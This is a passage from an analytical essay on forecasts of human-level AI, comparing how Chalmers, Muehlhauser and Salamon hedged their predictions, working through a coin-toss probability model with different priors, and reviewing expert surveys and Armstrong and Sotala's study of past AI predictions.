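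Chalmers also gave two opinions that were more specific than his argument needed. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades (by 2040), but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". If being surprised means giving something a probability of 10% or less, he gave a probability of more than 40% to its arriving between 2040 and 2100. He didn't qualify either opinion with "absent defeaters", so he was presumably allowing for wars and bans as well as technical difficulty.

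### From "may" to "significant probability"

Muehlhauser and Salamon changed their wording several times and discussed much of it in public, because Muehlhauser posted drafts on LessWrong and asked for comments. The 2011 abstract by Salamon and Bostrom gave no probability. The first draft, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, added a probability with a condition attached. The main claim no longer included that condition by December 2011, when Muehlhauser posted *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* under his username (lukeprog, 2011).

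| Version | Claim about human-level AI | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, 2011 | "May be created" this century | None |
| First draft | "Significant probability" within a century | "Barring global catastrophe" and other disruptions to science |
| Second draft, December 2011 | "Significant probability" within a century | None |
| Printed chapter, 2012 | "Significant probability" this century | The claim is "not scientific" |

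Dropping the condition about defeaters made the claim stronger. Chalmers's premise can be true even if a nuclear war prevents AI, because such a war is a defeater. The printed chapter instead lists such a disaster among the things that make AI less likely this century.

Another change made the claim more balanced. In the first draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon rejected 90% confidence that AI would succeed in the coming decade and 90% confidence that it would not arrive by the end of the century. Someone who gave AI a 95% chance by 2100 could have agreed with both. In the printed chapter, they reject 90% confidence either way about whether AI will arrive by the end of the century, which implies a probability between 10% and 90%.

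They also removed some dates. In the first draft, they suggested that brain emulation might be a fairly straightforward engineering problem and succeed "by 2070 if not 2030". In print, they wrote only that emulation seemed possible and that its development was more predictable than that of de novo AI. This was wise, given the gaps in the emulation roadmap, but it removed a prediction that readers could have checked within their lifetimes.

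Some readers who commented on drafts wanted more precision. One complained that the second draft's opening sentence, that humans may create human-level AI in this century, "says so little", but Muehlhauser and Salamon kept it almost unchanged. A reader of a later draft thought they could surely improve on "a significant probability" and asked for a probability density function, a curve showing how the probability is spread over the years. The printed chapter doesn't include one. Another reader, who had never read an article about AI before, couldn't see how the conclusion followed from the evidence.

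They did accept a reader's suggestion about why forecasts are needed. The drafts had said that uncertainty is no excuse for not predicting, because the results of present choices depend on when AI arrives. The reader proposed adding that the choices themselves imply predictions, since people who decline to fund safety research are acting as though AI is not near, whether or not they have thought about dates. The printed chapter makes this point in nearly the same words.

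Muehlhauser and Salamon called their claim "not scientific" because technological forecasting was not yet advanced enough, but they still considered it reasonable. Chalmers used similar words in the same year about his own timetable for brain emulation.

### Diggers and coin tosses

Before reaching that conclusion, Muehlhauser and Salamon reviewed several ways to predict AI and found problems with all of them. They began with studies showing that nearly everyone gives inaccurate probabilities and is usually overconfident. Weather forecasters are an exception, probably because they find out the next day whether they were right, which AI forecasters could not do.

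One way to estimate a date is to ask what share of human abilities machines can already match and how fast that share is growing. But there is no agreed list of abilities, nobody knows how much each one matters, and progress may not be steady. Someone who extrapolated from an infant's progress in calculus might expect the child to learn it in the year 3000, and be astonished when the child learned it at 17.

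Another method is to measure progress against research effort instead of time. A man who digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day should finish in 100 days, but he will finish much sooner if twenty more people join him with mechanical diggers. Past progress may be a poor guide for the same reason, but using this method to calculate a date would require knowing the total amount of research needed, just as the digger needs to know the length of the ditch.

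Muehlhauser and Salamon do give one method a mathematical form. They imagine that a coin has been tossed every year since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The coin has a fixed but unknown chance p of landing on "AI". By 2012 there had been 56 tosses without AI, which has a probability of

(1 − p)⁵⁶.

| Yearly chance of AI | Probability of 56 years without AI |
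|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

The record is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 10%, but it hardly distinguishes a chance of 1% (an average wait of a century) from one of 0.0001% (an average wait of a million years). Muehlhauser and Salamon recognise this and offer the model only as a starting point, which people should adjust as they consider other evidence.

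To turn the model into a forecast, one has to decide how plausible each value of p was before the tossing began. This is called a prior, and Muehlhauser and Salamon don't choose one. As an illustration, suppose that every value of p was equally plausible in 1956. After n years without AI, the probability of another m years without it is then

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

There were 88 years left in the century, so the probability of reaching the end of 2100 without AI is 57/145, or 39%. That gives AI a 61% chance. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to values of p close to 0 or 1. The probability of another m years without AI is then approximately

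√((n + ¼) / (n + m + ¼)) = √(56.25 / 144.25) ≈ 62%,

which leaves AI a 38% chance. A third person might have thought in 1956 that the yearly chance was either 1% or 0.0001%, with equal probability. For that person, the chance of AI by 2100 is 21%.

The same 56 years of evidence can support a probability of 21%, 38% or 61%, depending on the prior, and all three fit the phrase "significant probability". The two standard priors are also hard to take seriously as opinions about AI, because both imply that AI research in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in the first year.

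The forecast also depends on when the tossing begins. Muehlhauser and Salamon mention two other starting points, Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in 2008. If all values of p are equally plausible, starting in 1950 gives a 58% chance of AI by 2100, while starting in 2008 gives 95%, because four years of failure are very little evidence.

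The estimate also depends on research effort. Each toss can stand for a fixed amount of research instead of a year. If research effort has doubled every 20 years since 1956 and continues to do so, only about 4% of the research that will be done by 2100 had been done by 2012. The chance of AI by 2100 then rises from 61% to 96%, or from 38% to 80% with the Jeffreys prior. The model is useful for ruling out very high yearly chances of AI, but people with different assumptions don't have to accept its forecast.

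### Speed bumps and accelerators

Muehlhauser and Salamon's last approach was to list what might slow AI down or speed it up. They call the first group "speed bumps": an end to Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination, which includes deliberate prevention. Thorstad later made the shortage of easy discoveries central to his criticism. A reader of the first draft had already raised it, objecting that each discovery was becoming more expensive.

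Their list of things that could help AI includes faster science in general, along with hardware, algorithms, data and brain science. They report that the number of scientific papers published each year grew by a third between 2002 and 2007, largely because of growth in countries such as China and India. Researchers were also getting better tools, such as the blogs that mathematicians in the Polymath Project were using to solve open problems together.

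The last two accelerators are incentives. As programs match people at more kinds of work, employers will want to replace expensive workers with cheap machines. And once AI seems close, governments and companies will see a large advantage in building it first, which could start an arms race. These incentives get stronger as AI approaches, so they could speed up progress just as the remaining problems get harder. The predictions about incentives have also been fairly accurate, since companies have rapidly increased their spending on computing for AI.

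The lists don't include any estimate of how much each item matters, so nobody can add the items up to get a date. Hardware appears on both sides, because an end to Moore's law would slow AI down, but computers would probably still be much more powerful in a few decades. The lists do support the decision to reject 90% confidence either way.

### Surveys of experts

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave little weight to expert opinion. They thought experts often predict little better than other people, and that methods of combining expert opinions had not proved useful for long-term forecasting. But they noted that few if any experts expected AI within five years, while many expected it by 2050 or 2100.

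One of the two surveys available to the authors was Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel's *How long until human-level AI?* (2011), which reported the opinions of people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. (Ben Goertzel later wrote the chapter on bottlenecks with Loosemore.) According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), 21 people answered, and they thought even $100 billion in extra funding would change their estimated dates by only a few years. If they were right, money was not the main limit, which fits the view that progress in AI depended on new ideas.

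Seventeen of the 21 were actively doing AI research, but six were PhD students, and AI Impacts considers the group "probably highly selected for being optimistic". People who doubt that general AI is coming have little reason to attend a conference about building it. Even so, Baum and colleagues found strong disagreement about when the main milestones would come, and in what order.

For the second survey, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. Participants had to assume that no global catastrophe halted progress, much as Chalmers sets defeaters aside in his argument. Half of the dates given for a 50% chance of human-level AI were between 2040 and 2080, but the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought it would never happen. Philosophers, computer scientists and other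 academics gave similar answers on most subjects, though a survey this small could have missed quite large differences.

The Oxford survey also asked participants how likely IBM's Watson was to win at *Jeopardy!* that February. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. One forecast about the following month is very little evidence of how well participants could predict the middle of the century. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the whole survey with "a large grain of salt".

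A larger survey came too late for the 2012 chapter. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. In total, 170 people answered.

| Survey | Answers | What machines must do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
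|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Do most jobs at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates are medians. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reports response rates from 10% for the Greek association to 65% for people at the general AI conferences, so enthusiasts probably had a disproportionate influence on the medians. The most cited researchers are the best check on this, and their median for a 50% chance was also 2040. But only 29% of them replied, and those with no interest in the question may have ignored it.

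Chalmers was more cautious than these groups about the near future. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, while respondents in two of the three surveys gave the surveys' milestones an even chance of being reached by that year. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected machines to go from human level to superintelligence in less than 30 years, which agrees with Chalmers's "within decades", but they had no more evidence than he did about how fast that step would be.

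### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala examined the record of such forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including 95 about when it would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range. They did not adjust dates for superintelligence or partial AI, so the comparison mixes somewhat different events.

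There was good reason to expect these predictions to be poor. People become skilled at a task when they repeat it and quickly learn how well they did, but AI forecasters were predicting a single event that had never happened. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished hard work from insight. Managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. A forecast based on steady work is therefore useful only if its author can show that no new ideas are needed.

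The predicted dates were widely scattered, and experts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for this poor record. They rejected the first, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found some support for the second, that people always predict that AI is about twenty years away, because 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

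Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly concluded from these similar proportions that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to an error in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Sotala (2016) agreed that he had coded the data in one way and a misunderstanding had followed about what it meant. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The mistake doesn't affect the combined result that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, because that count includes both experts and non-experts.

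Armstrong and Sotala also counted it against current predictions that they looked like the 15 that had already failed. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. That excludes most long-range forecasts, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short horizons.

Published predictions may also be unrepresentative of researchers' views. When the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London in 1972, most thought that human-level AI was at least fifty years away, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala count that poll as a single prediction in their data. The saying that AI is "always twenty years away" may therefore describe people who announce dates better than it describes researchers in general.

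Their main recommendation, to be much less certain about any date for AI, still holds despite these problems. It also supports the caution of Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon, though it doesn't show that they chose good hedges.

### What would have proved them wrong

Armstrong and Sotala observed that adding caveats to a prediction makes it more likely to be true but less informative, because it rules out fewer possible futures. "Significant probability" rules out very little, since someone who thinks the chance of AI by 2100 is 15% and someone who thinks it is 85% can both accept it. One common way of scoring forecasts squares the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If AI arrives by 2100, the 15% forecast gets a penalty of 0.72 and the 85% forecast gets 0.02. Muehlhauser and Salamon's forecast can't be scored because it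 doesn't give a numerical probability.

They didn't need more precise dates to show that safety research was worth doing, since even a 15% chance of such an important event would be enough. Chalmers had argued that a 1% chance would justify having a hundred people think about it. But precision matters to anyone deciding when to do the research. A 50% chance of AI by 2100 could mean that AI will probably come either by 2040 or not at all this century, or that it is very unlikely before 2080, and these possibilities call for different plans.

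Chalmers's premise does have a time limit, but one so long that nobody alive in 2010 could expect to see it pass. He chose the period partly to make his premises more plausible, as he acknowledged in 2012. This is acceptable for a philosophical argument, because critics can challenge its reasons without waiting centuries, as several did. His two personal opinions serve as a forecast, the first of which will be tested by 2040, and he was right to keep them separate from the premise.

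More recent surveys suggest that Chalmers's prediction might be wrong. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a more demanding standard than Chalmers's. AI Impacts records that a similar survey a year earlier gave a date of 2060. If the researchers surveyed in 2023 are right, the chance of meeting Chalmers's standard by 2040 must be well above the 10% that his word "surprised" suggests.

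Researchers' forecasts may not be reliable, because their answers depended heavily on the question. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Every occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion about when AI would reach the human level.

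Precise numbers can also mislead readers who don't know what they measure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts about AI, asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario for 2030. The average prediction was 23%. In 2025 the institute had to correct a report that presented these predictions as probabilities that the scenario would happen. 23% of a panel could choose a scenario that everyone on it considers unlikely, or one that later turns out to have been certain.

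The 2023 survey's date of 2047 for an even chance of human-level AI is consistent with both Chalmers's "over one-half" before 2100 and Muehlhauser and Salamon's "significant probability". If the right date were 2116, it would contradict Chalmers's estimate but not Muehlhauser and Salamon's, because only Chalmers gave a figure. The evidence Muehlhauser and Salamon had justified their caution about the date, but they could have followed their readers' advice and given a range of probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, with a warning that the numbers were guesses.

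They were just as vague about what would follow, expecting an explosion "fairly rapidly" after human-level AI. Chalmers was more specific, setting a limit of decades for each remaining step. Both periods begin only when human-level AI exists, and the two definitions of it could give different starting dates, since a machine might match an average person years before it could do nearly everything that people can.
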